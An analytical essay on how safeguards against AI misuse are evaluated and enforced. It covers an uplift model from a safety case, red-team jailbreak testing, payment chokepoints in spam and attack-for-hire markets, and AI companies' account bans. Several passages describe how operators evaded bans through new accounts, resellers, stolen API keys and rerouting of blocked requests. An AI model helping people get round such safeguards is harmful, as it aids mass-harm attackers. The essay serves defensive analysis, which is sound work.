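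Lost revenue cannot measure how much a safeguard hinders someone who seeks mass harm rather than money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures delay instead. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a chosen threshold. The paper's example concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who would have to spend more than two weeks attempting to cause large-scale harm.

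An AI company asks experts to write requests that represent the help an attacker would need. A *red team*, a group paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. The company records how many requests each member succeeds with and how long they spend evading the safeguards. It plots the results as a curve showing how much effort it takes to get a given amount of help.

Account bans complicate the test, because red team members who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore test bans separately. In the main test, the company tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot try. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*,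 a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, describes combining the results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down, so the effects of refusals and bans can both be expressed in hours.

The *uplift model* converts those hours into risk:

Annual risk = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The average chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. The company calculates the risk with no assistant, then with the protected assistant. The difference between them is the uplift that remains despite the safeguards. To work out how safeguards change the chance of success, Clymer and colleagues use this equation:

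p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In the equation, r is the number of requests completed, Q is the number a person can use per day, and p is the chance of success after a given time. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. The equation means that the attacker can reach the same chance of success, but needs E(r) more time to do so.

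For example, suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year. With an unprotected assistant, they need 100 requests at five a day, so after 20 days they have a 10% chance of success. Safeguards add 30 days, and doing the same work without the assistant takes 80 days. If 40 people would persist for 20 days, 10 for 50 days and 5 for 80 days, the expected number of successful attacks is:

- 4 with the unprotected assistant,
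- 1 with the protected assistant,
- 0.5 with no assistant.

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 3.5 successful attacks a year to 0.5. If they added more than 60 days, attackers would do better without the assistant, and strengthening the safeguards further would prevent no additional attacks.

The same model can include controls outside the AI company. Clymer and colleagues explain that such measures reduce either the chance of success or the damage a successful attack does. Suppose supplier checks in the example halve everyone's chance of success. The expected number of attacks then falls from 1 to 0.5 with the protected assistant, and from 0.5 to 0.25 with no assistant. A company could compare this reduction with the benefit of a better classifier, but it would first need a credible estimate of how well the supplier checks work.

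Not all risk models include safeguards in this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers can already use the relevant AI capabilities, though it acknowledges that in practice this depends on whether they can get past the safeguards. The assumption is useful for estimating what attackers could do with a capability, but not for deciding whether a company should next spend money on classifiers or identity checks.

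Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They assume that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They say some of their assumptions are false, and recommend choosing values that overestimate the risk. But a company that overestimates the risk too much would restrict its assistant unnecessarily.

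The result also depends heavily on how E(r) grows. If every request requires fresh effort, an attacker who needs more help faces a longer delay. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, further requests may take almost no extra time. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of this kind and found that risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a response within one month would have been fast enough. That conclusion holds only for slow attacks. They say their approach is hard to justify when someone could do significant harm with a few requests, and they leave very fast attacks as an open problem.

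Finally, an estimate of the risk an assistant adds depends on the baseline. If another company's model offers the same help with weaker safeguards, the assistant can appear to add little risk because the existing risk is already high. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that attackers whom one model stops could look for another. An estimate of the risk one assistant adds therefore doesn't measure how safe the public is.

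### Questions to ask about any step

The spam studies and the uplift model suggest five questions for deciding whether a step is worth defending.

1. *Is the step necessary?* A shop selling counterfeit goods needs some way to get paid, but it does not need email. Its advertisers can find customers through search results or social media instead. Blocking an optional step can still help, but defenders should expect attackers to change their methods.

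2. *How many substitutes are there?* The relevant number is how many suppliers would serve the attacker, which may be far smaller than the whole market. Substitutes can also be of a different kind, such as doing the work without AI or using a hijacked computer instead of a rented server.

3. *How long does replacement take?* The answer matters only in comparison with how quickly defenders can act. Thomas and colleagues describe how luxury brands seized tens of thousands of domains from sellers of counterfeits. Each seizure typically took two months, and the sellers kept new domains ready, so their sales continued to flourish. Replacement can also become easier over time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that considers whether attackers can afford an attack and get access to restricted materials and laboratories. The developer also expects money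 to become less of a barrier as the costs of training and adapting AI fall.

4. *Who can see the step, and can they act on it?* Card payments carry a code for the type of business. In the spam study, 85% of pharmacy purchases had the correct code, so the banks had a good idea of what the shops sold. Levchenko and colleagues thought this was partly because Visa fined banks heavily for disguised transactions. Thomas and colleagues later reported that some criminals labeled drug sales as cosmetics or groceries, so a step can become harder to see once defenders start watching it. Those who can see the problem may also have little reason to stop it. Registrars, for example, earn money from every domain they sell to a criminal.

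5. *Who else would be affected?* A bank that serves spammers may also have honest customers, who would suffer if other banks refused its payments. Thomas and colleagues cite Microsoft's action against No-IP, an internet service that criminals were abusing, as a takedown that caused collateral damage. The best targets are resources that attackers struggle to replace and almost nobody else needs.

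## Payment in spam, fraud and AI services

Levchenko and colleagues argued in 2011 that payment was the weakest point in the spam business, because three banks handled almost all the payments. They had not yet seen anyone act on the idea, but Visa and several brand owners began to do so that year. Some of the same researchers kept placing orders to see the effect, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reported the results.

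### Who takes part in a card payment

A card payment involves at least five parties. The *cardholder* gives a card number to the *merchant*, who passes it to the merchant's own bank, the *acquiring bank*. That bank sends a request through a *card network*, such as Visa, to the *issuing bank*, which gave the cardholder the card. The issuing bank approves or refuses the payment, often within seconds. It can consider the amount, the country and a code for the merchant's type of business. The money typically follows within about a day.

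A customer can dispute a charge months after paying, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund and the fees. This risk is why so few banks accept high-risk merchants such as online pharmacies. Such merchants may pay 10% or more of their revenue in fees if they find a bank or payment company, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%.

Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, to cover refunds and fines. If someone complains that the merchant is breaking the law, the merchant can lose all the money held back. Suppose a shop sells $1 million worth of pills a month and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days. The bank then has about $600,000 of the shop's money at any time. If the bank closes the account, the shop may lose that sum as well as the sales it misses while looking for another bank. McCoy and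 colleagues say the amount at stake was over $1 million in many cases.

### Closing the accounts of counterfeit sellers

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programs over two years, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 went through. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints against the programs' merchant accounts. To make a complaint, a brand owner bought one of its own products from a shop and gave the evidence to the card network. The network identified the shop's bank and told it to act or face fines. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

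The researchers then looked at what happened when they next ordered from the same program after an account went out of use. Some of these accounts had received a complaint, while others had closed for different reasons.

| Accounts that went out of use | Next payment through the same bank | Next payment through a different bank | No more successful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
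| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |

Complaints forced both kinds of seller to change banks, but only the software sellers became more likely to stop taking payments altogether. Sixteen accounts is a small sample, but the sellers' own messages support this finding. In November 2011, one software program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon after, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programs had closed. That was a slight exaggeration, because two programs kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products.

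McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it covered every program and pursued each new account. A bank that accepted a software seller could expect a complaint almost immediately, so even banks that specialized in high-risk merchants had no reason to accept one. The complaints against pharmacies were less comprehensive, and the pharmacy trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable.

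Pharmacies still suffered, and one of their advertisers wrote, "Visa is burning us with napalm." To avoid selling to investigators, some programs began phoning new customers or asking for a copy of their ID, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. Others accepted only existing customers, or sold generic drugs to give brand owners less to complain about. The share of pharmacy payments with a false business code rose from about 10% to almost 50%. Some sellers sent payments through unrelated businesses, but many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out. Most of these changes kept the payments going but left sellers with fewer customers or a less reliable account.

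The study covered only Visa, and the researchers could not always tell whether an order failed because the shop had lost its bank or because it had recognized them. It was also an observational study of a campaign that brand owners chose to run. Still, it shows that payment was hard to replace while someone kept up the pressure, and much easier otherwise.

### An attack service loses PayPal

vDOS was a website that attacked other websites for a fee, flooding them with traffic until they went offline. Customers paid between $5 and $300 for a subscription. According to Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, in *Booted*, it earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. The figures are unusually reliable because they come from the service's own database, which someone hacked and leaked.

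Most of the money came through PayPal. Researchers posed as buyers at nearly two dozen such services to identify their PayPal accounts, and in response PayPal began seizing the accounts and the money in them. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, reported that vDOS's revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month in mid-2015, just before PayPal's action began to affect it, and fell to just over $20,000 in the last full month of data. The number of attacks fell by about 40%, although the attack records were incomplete.

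In August 2015, PayPal payments to vDOS were $12,458 below their previous monthly average, while Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, making up about half of the loss. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that people who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, and most customers who had relied on PayPal never came back. vDOS also tried other companies that could process cards, but income from those payments fell from $18,167 in September to $1,700 the following June, probably because the companies learned what they were processing payments for.

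By July 2016, Bitcoin was the only payment method vDOS had left. The service had lost half its revenue, but the rest no longer depended on a company that could close its account. Its costs were so low that it was still profitable, and it stopped only when Israeli police arrested two alleged operators that September. Similar services survived for years. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied an ongoing international effort to take them down. PayPal's action greatly reduced the harm from one service for about a year, which was worthwhile but did not come close to closing the market.

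### What cryptocurrency has changed

The counterfeit software sellers also tried Bitcoin, without success. In 2025, however, cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI. Only 18% of complaints involved cryptocurrency, so the average loss was much larger than in other complaints.

The difference probably comes more from the people paying than from the technology. Someone who wanted cheap pills or an attack on a rival's website could give up if paying became inconvenient. A victim of a cryptocurrency investment scam expects to buy cryptocurrency, and the scammer patiently helps with each step. No acquiring bank is involved that could withhold revenue or be held responsible for refunds, and the scammer can replace a receiving address as easily as a spammer could replace a domain name.

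Scammers still take card payments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that credit cards were the payment method people mentioned most often when reporting fraud in 2025, although people lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Foreign scammers need a payment processor to take card payments from Americans. In 2025 Paddle, a British payment processor, agreed to pay $5 million to settle the FTC's allegations that it had collected payments for tech-support scammers in Cyprus. The FTC now gives priority to cases against companies that help foreign scammers, because the scammers themselves are difficult and expensive to pursue.

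Many victims also have to withdraw money from a bank before they can buy cryptocurrency, which gives the bank or the police a chance to warn them. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people in the middle of an investment scam and contacts them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million. One victim had been about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account.

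Since October 2024, the UK has required payment companies to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's companies share the cost, so the company that holds the scammer's account now has an incentive to prevent fraud, as an acquiring bank does in card payments.

An independent evaluation of the UK's reimbursement rules found that losses over Faster Payments, the country's system for quick transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Yet Seers reported for Reuters that total losses to transfer scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Both findings can be true. The PSR, Britain's payments regulator, explains that the evaluation dates a scam by when the victim paid, while the banks' figures use the date the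 bank closed the case. The reimbursement rules also exclude international payments.

Some of the fraud may have moved to transfers the rules do not cover. The consumer group Which? pointed to sharp increases in international transfers and transfers within the same bank. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that carried out the evaluation, concluded in *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that the benefits probably outweighed any such shift and the costs to payment companies.

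The type of scam matters as well. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that losses from fake invoices and impersonation fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from investment, romance and purchase scams reached record highs. UK Finance, which represents the banks, uses these figures to argue that technology companies should share the cost, since 66% of transfer scams begin online. Banks would gain from that change, but the pattern in losses is plausible, because a bank may find it harder to talk a customer out of a payment when the customer has spent weeks getting to know the person who asked for it.

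### What OpenAI could see of a scam

The Cambodian network described at the start was one of these patient operations. OpenAI divides the network's scams into the "ping" (contacting a target), the "zing" (creating emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). The network used ChatGPT to help with the wording at each stage, but contacted victims and collected payments through other companies' services. Victims paid "activation fees", invented fines and deposits to unlock rewards, then sent the scammers screenshots of their transfers as proof.

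OpenAI learned about these losses only from what the scammers wrote. Some scammers mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total. Its investigation, which began with a lead from WhatsApp, found material that a messaging company or bank would be unlikely to have, such as records of workers' debts. An AI company can therefore add a lot to an investigation, even if it is poorly placed to start one or to stop a payment.

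Blocking scammers' contact with their targets also has limits. In October 2025, OpenAI described another likely Cambodian operation. After WhatsApp banned its investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups, and tried to carry on. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. People who identify a scam this way can refuse to pay even when no company has noticed it.

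### Paying is easier than getting paid

Payment may be a less promising place to stop AI misuse than these cases suggest, because the attackers in them had to receive money. Spam shops and vDOS needed an account that could accept payments from thousands of strangers. Someone who misuses an AI model only has to make a payment, so in the card system the attacker is the cardholder and the AI company is the merchant.

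Payment is a much weaker chokepoint for AI services than it was for spam. Few banks would serve a counterfeit pharmacy, but many issue cards, and an AI subscription gives them no reason for suspicion. Attackers sometimes pay with stolen cards or virtual cards (card numbers issued without a physical card). If the service has a free version, they may not have to pay at all.

Cardholders also have no revenue that can be withheld. If an attacker pays $20 for a month of access and the provider bans the account halfway through, the attacker loses $10 worth of access, whereas the pharmacy in the earlier example stood to lose $600,000. If the card was stolen, the attacker loses nothing, and the AI company may have to refund the card's owner and pay a fee. This gives AI companies a commercial reason to detect stolen cards, but detecting them does not help catch an attacker who pays with a legitimate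 card.

The analogy works much better for people who build a business on misuse. The dating-app studio that Anthropic banned sold in-app coins, so it needed a way to collect its users' money. The same is true of a *reseller*, a service that passes other people's requests to an AI model through accounts it controls, without the provider's permission. A reseller that has to collect fees from many customers is in much the same position as vDOS. If it loses its payment account, customers who do not want to pay in cryptocurrency may leave.

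### What payment signals can still do

*Priceless* contains some incidental evidence about screening buyers. The counterfeit shops wanted to keep out the researchers, much as an AI company wants to keep out attackers. Even shops selling plainly illegal goods used commercial software to check whether a customer's location matched their billing and delivery addresses. Some also rejected cards from particular banks, or orders from IP addresses linked to earlier failed orders.

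This screening made the researchers' work slower and more expensive, but they still completed most of their orders. The shops with the strictest checks, which asked for ID, also lost real customers. An AI company should expect similar results. Payment checks can stop careless attackers and add costs for careful ones, but checks strict enough to stop a determined buyer will also drive away many honest customers.

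Payment details may be more useful for connecting accounts than for judging them one at a time. In a bank fraud example from the FBI, a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in March 2025, and the FBI had the bank freeze it. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

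An AI company could similarly use a shared card to find other accounts linked to one it has banned. The link would be weaker evidence than in the FBI's case, because colleagues and family members share cards, and there would be no link if the attacker used a different card for every account. Payment records can also help police identify someone, unless the card was stolen. The company can discover the theft when the card's owner disputes the charge, but that may happen weeks after the attacker got what they wanted.

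Payment signals are most useful against misuse that takes a long time or a lot of computing, because the card's owner is more likely to notice a large bill and the provider has more reason to check it. They are less useful against someone who needs only a few answers and can pay once and leave.

### Harms without payment from victims

Controls on receiving money do nothing against spies or people planning a biological attack, because neither needs revenue. Propaganda and harassment can also succeed without the target paying anything.

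The money can also come from someone other than the victim. The websites that vDOS attacked paid it nothing, but its customers had to pay, so PayPal could still reduce the number of attacks. A defender should therefore ask whether anyone has to pay the attacker. Someone usually does when the attacker sells attacks to others, but often no one does when people use a model to carry out their own attack.

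Even when victims do pay, blocking the payment may not prevent most of the harm. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish intimate images of someone, often to get money or more images. People under 20 filed 11,316 sextortion reports with the FBI in 2025, with losses of about $1.3 million, or roughly $115 per report. Those losses reflect almost nothing of what the victims went through, and blocking a payment would not get the images back. Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, had reported losses of just over $32 million. The FBI warns that this total usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs. An organization suffers those losses whether or not it pays.

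### Lawful businesses that lose their accounts

The same features that make payment a chokepoint for criminals also put honest merchants at risk. The high-risk category that McCoy and colleagues describe includes pornography, gambling and direct marketing, which are legal in many places. These businesses pay higher fees, wait longer for their money, and may not find a bank at all. Some of the complaints in the study relied on evidence from test purchases, but a payment company that acts on suspicion has much less evidence.

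The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker described FastPings, an internet services company for people who played the video game Minecraft. A new product brought in almost $300,000 a month through PayPal, which the company needed to pay its hosting bills. PayPal cracked down within two months. Sudden growth at a small company can look like fraud, and withholding an honest business's revenue can ruin it before anyone corrects the mistake. Other businesses in the article had no money while they waited for PayPal to release their funds.

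Frozen accounts can also belong to victims. The owner of the account in the Missouri case had fallen for a different scam and was following instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The bank was right to freeze the money, but no one could tell from the freeze alone who was guilty.

An AI company's mistaken rejection of a card is usually easier to tolerate than a mistaken freeze, because the customer loses access to one service but keeps their income. The exception is customers who have built their own business on the model.

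## Banning accounts and what it costs to come back

An AI company can close the account a scammer uses to access its model, though it cannot freeze the scammer's bank account. How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on how quickly they can get another account.

### From a signal to a ban

Enforcement starts with a sign of possible misuse. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of harm, and compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It also accepts reports from users. OpenAI's human investigators search for accounts that may be defrauding people. Tips from other companies can also start a case, as WhatsApp's did with the Cambodian scammers.

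A blocked request can also prompt an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application. The project aimed to alter the transmissibility and immune evasion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for months. The classifier blocked every exchange about the project, but Anthropic still investigated, partly because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

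That investigation led from one application to an online platform that gave dozens of life-sciences researchers access to Claude in regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic also looks for activity linked to particular institutions. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

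Investigators then try to attribute the accounts to a person or organization, usually from circumstantial evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, although Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones, and they mostly worked mainland business hours. Occasionally the evidence is more direct, as when some members of a scam network gave their occupation as "scammer" while asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

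Investigators often cannot name who is behind a group of accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that produced covert propaganda. Users in one group uploaded internal work reports, and OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The other group used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. One of that group's X accounts had also shared images from an earlier operation, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to link the group to that operation.

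A company can ban an account without knowing who owns it, so attribution matters more for finding the owner's other accounts. Anthropic says it "disrupted" a weapons project only when it banned every account it could link to the people involved. The Iranian operator who built spying tools had free accounts in 16 single-user organizations on Claude, so closing one would have made little difference.

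A ban also cannot take back what the model has already produced. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

After a ban, companies often share *indicators*, such as domain names and network addresses, that help others recognize the same operation. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published some indicators and sent others privately to Apple and Google. It also notified the AI companies whose models the studio had used for other tasks.

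Sharing matters because an operation can continue without the model. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and only those platforms could remove them.

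The last step is to watch for the attacker's return. After banning the Russia-based buyer who was getting around European trade controls, Anthropic added monitoring for attempts to open new accounts.

### What the published totals show

The companies' threat reports describe selected cases, and Anthropic says the cases in its own are not typical. Anthropic publishes totals separately. The table combines the latest figures, from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with figures from the January 2026 edition, the 2025 edition and an earlier version called *Platform Security* (2025).

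| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and Anthropic does not explain why. The figures count accounts, and a single operation can register thousands, so the number of people misusing Claude did not necessarily rise as much. The figures also include bans for reasons other than harmful use. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one such reason.

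OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for banned accounts. The page does link to legally required data on moderation in the European Union. However, the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company recorded warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access.

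Anthropic's totals do not show how many banned users came back, or how soon, so a rising number of bans could mean that the company is catching more attackers or catching the same ones more often.

### What a new account costs

The prices of fake accounts give some idea of how easily attackers can replace the accounts they lose. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, and merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day.

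The researchers found a way to recognize the merchants' accounts from traces of bulk registration, and Twitter used it to disable an estimated 95% of them in the mass suspension mentioned earlier. Immediately afterwards, the team ordered about 14,000 more accounts, and 90% were useless because Twitter had already suspended them. One merchant wrote, "All of the stock got suspended", and added that every seller had the same problem. Two weeks later, only 54% of a new batch were useless. The researchers saw no appreciable rise in price at any point.

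A check at registration can have a more lasting effect than banning the accounts merchants have for sale. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents, or for 45 cents to $1.50 if the account had passed a phone check. The researchers could not verify that these offers were genuine, but the price difference suggests that the phone check was the most expensive part of the account.

Phone checks are now common, and there is a large market for getting past them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and others, introduced an index that tracks what vendors charge for a text-message verification on more than 500 online platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* lists average prices for the year to July 2025.

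| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Some buyers pay more than these prices for a working account. When the team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. A buyer who had to pay for every attempt would pay the first vendor for about five attempts to get one account.

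High prices in one country help only if attackers can't easily use accounts from another. WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number, which reveals its country, so a propaganda campaign needs local numbers. In the month before a national election, the price of verifying an account in the country voting rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election without most readers noticing. The global average price was $1.02 for WhatsApp and about 8 cents for Meta.

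Laws against the trade have so far had mixed effects. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025. But vendors operating from Russia kept selling verifications from other countries. The UK has passed a law banning SIM farms, which hold the thousands of SIM cards that these services use, and the index could show whether prices rise once the law takes effect.

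The university's figures do not include a price for any AI service, but if an AI company asked only for a phone number, 1,000 US verifications would cost about $260 at the average price. A paid subscription costs far more than the verification, so the effect of a ban depends heavily on how soon it comes. An attacker who pays $20 for a month's access and 26 cents for a verification would spend about $20 a month if the company bans each account after a month, and about $600 a month if it bans each account after a day, unless free accounts are an option.

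### An operator who returned within days

The life-sciences platform shows how quickly a well-organized operator can recover. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic. It also warned government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the platform's developer was working on it again, using consumer subscriptions under new names.

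The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through companies with a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which Anthropic keeps no record of the conversations. Anthropic can ban an account only for behavior it can see. It concluded from its biological cases that safe access to advanced biology would require checking users and their institutions, and retaining enough data to identify misuse.

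The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic inferred from this material that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal, which it might not have learned if the ban had kept the researchers out. But a company that watches a returning user to learn more is still helping them. Anthropic says it is banning the accounts it detects.

Refusals seem to have caused the platform more trouble than bans. Its developers replaced their banned accounts, but they redesigned their product because of the classifier. They said their academic customers were sensitive to blocked requests, and had built a way to send those requests to a competitor's model. When they tested a new version of the service after the ban, they treated it as a failure if such a request reached Claude.

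This was one operator, and Anthropic does not report what the interruption cost or whether any customers left. A business with developers and paying users can also recover more easily than someone working alone. Even so, the case is poor evidence that an account is a hard step to avoid. In the spam trade, a shop typically needed days or weeks to replace its payment account and could lose a large sum in withheld revenue. The platform's operator needed only days and had no comparable sum at risk.

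### Accounts with many users

Account-level enforcement is based on the assumption that an account's behavior reveals something about a person, but resellers make that assumption unreliable. The grant application mentioned earlier, for work with live orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), came from an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and the application was a tiny part of that activity.

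An investigator reviewing the whole account would see unrelated work from different customers. One customer's virology requests might appear among another's software questions, and the registration might name neither of them. It would be difficult to tell whether two suspicious requests came from the same person. One person's requests may also be spread over several accounts, so no single account contains enough to cause concern.

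Resellers also change who pays for a ban. Someone who opened their own account has to replace it, but a reseller's customer may barely notice the ban because the reseller switches to another account. The reseller pays for the replacement and can divide the cost among all its customers. If a new account costs $20 and 12 people share it, each would pay less than $2.

Some customers are victims themselves. Anthropic describes a group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Banning one of those accounts for its later activity would penalize a customer who had already been cheated.

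### Stolen keys

An *API key* is a secret code that lets a company's software use an AI model at that company's expense. Attackers can steal keys the same way they steal passwords. One of the criminals Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a stolen key for about three weeks. In that time, the attackers broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. A lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

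Anthropic says that such keys give attackers something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The cover is the most serious problem for enforcement. A long record of normal business use is ordinarily a reason to trust an account, and an attacker who steals the account's key can benefit from that record.

When an attacker uses a stolen key, banning the whole account would punish the victim and could break products that depend on the model. Canceling the key is a better response, but it only helps once someone notices the theft. After that, how easily the attacker can get another key depends largely on how many other companies have left theirs exposed. Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems, not its own, so much of the work of protecting keys falls to customers.

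An attacker can use a stolen key only for the models that its owner can use, so tightly restricted models are harder to reach than ordinary ones. Another criminal group took keys from an AI company's testing system and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group wanted a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach that version failed.

### Acting against the whole network

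Individual accounts are easy to replace, so Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of suspicious accounts and act against all of them at once. It looks for irregular patterns in account data that suggest a common operator. The orthopoxvirus account, for example, shared infrastructure with a large group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Most of the dating-app studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general measures against account abuse.

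Banning a whole network of accounts at once can raise the cost of replacing them. A reseller that loses one account in a thousand can carry on with the rest, but one that loses them all has nothing to sell until it rebuilds. Because unrelated customers often share a network, banning it would affect many kinds of misuse. But this fails if the operator keeps accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Some accounts in that group also carried traffic for two other Chinese companies.

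Broader bans also affect more people who have done nothing harmful. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was developing software for attack drones. The team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Closing all nine makes sense if the same people could move the weapons project to another account. It would be much harder to justify if the accounts shared only an office or network address.

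### Wrongful bans

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the number it imposed. This counts only the mistakes it acknowledged, and many wrongly banned people may never have appealed. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. The true number is probably much lower, because someone who registers accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal each ban, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much lower. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled from the previous half-year, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both.

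Attackers also appeal suspensions. After the mass suspension on Twitter, only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter's staff judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. From the rest, Thomas and colleagues estimated that fewer than 6 in every 100,000 suspensions were mistaken. This estimate leaves out anyone who was wrongly suspended and did not appeal. It also comes from a method designed to find bulk registrations, and an investigator who has to infer a user's purpose from scientific questions is likely to make more mistakes.

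Social media companies have been banning people for longer than AI companies have, and there is outside evidence about their decisions. Since June 2025, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, has let people in the European Union challenge suspensions on six platforms, none of them an AI chatbot. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it had received more than 14,000 such requests by March 2026, of which over 5,000 fell within its scope. It could examine the evidence in fewer than 150 cases, because the platforms usually did not supply the post that had led to the suspension. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it could examine.

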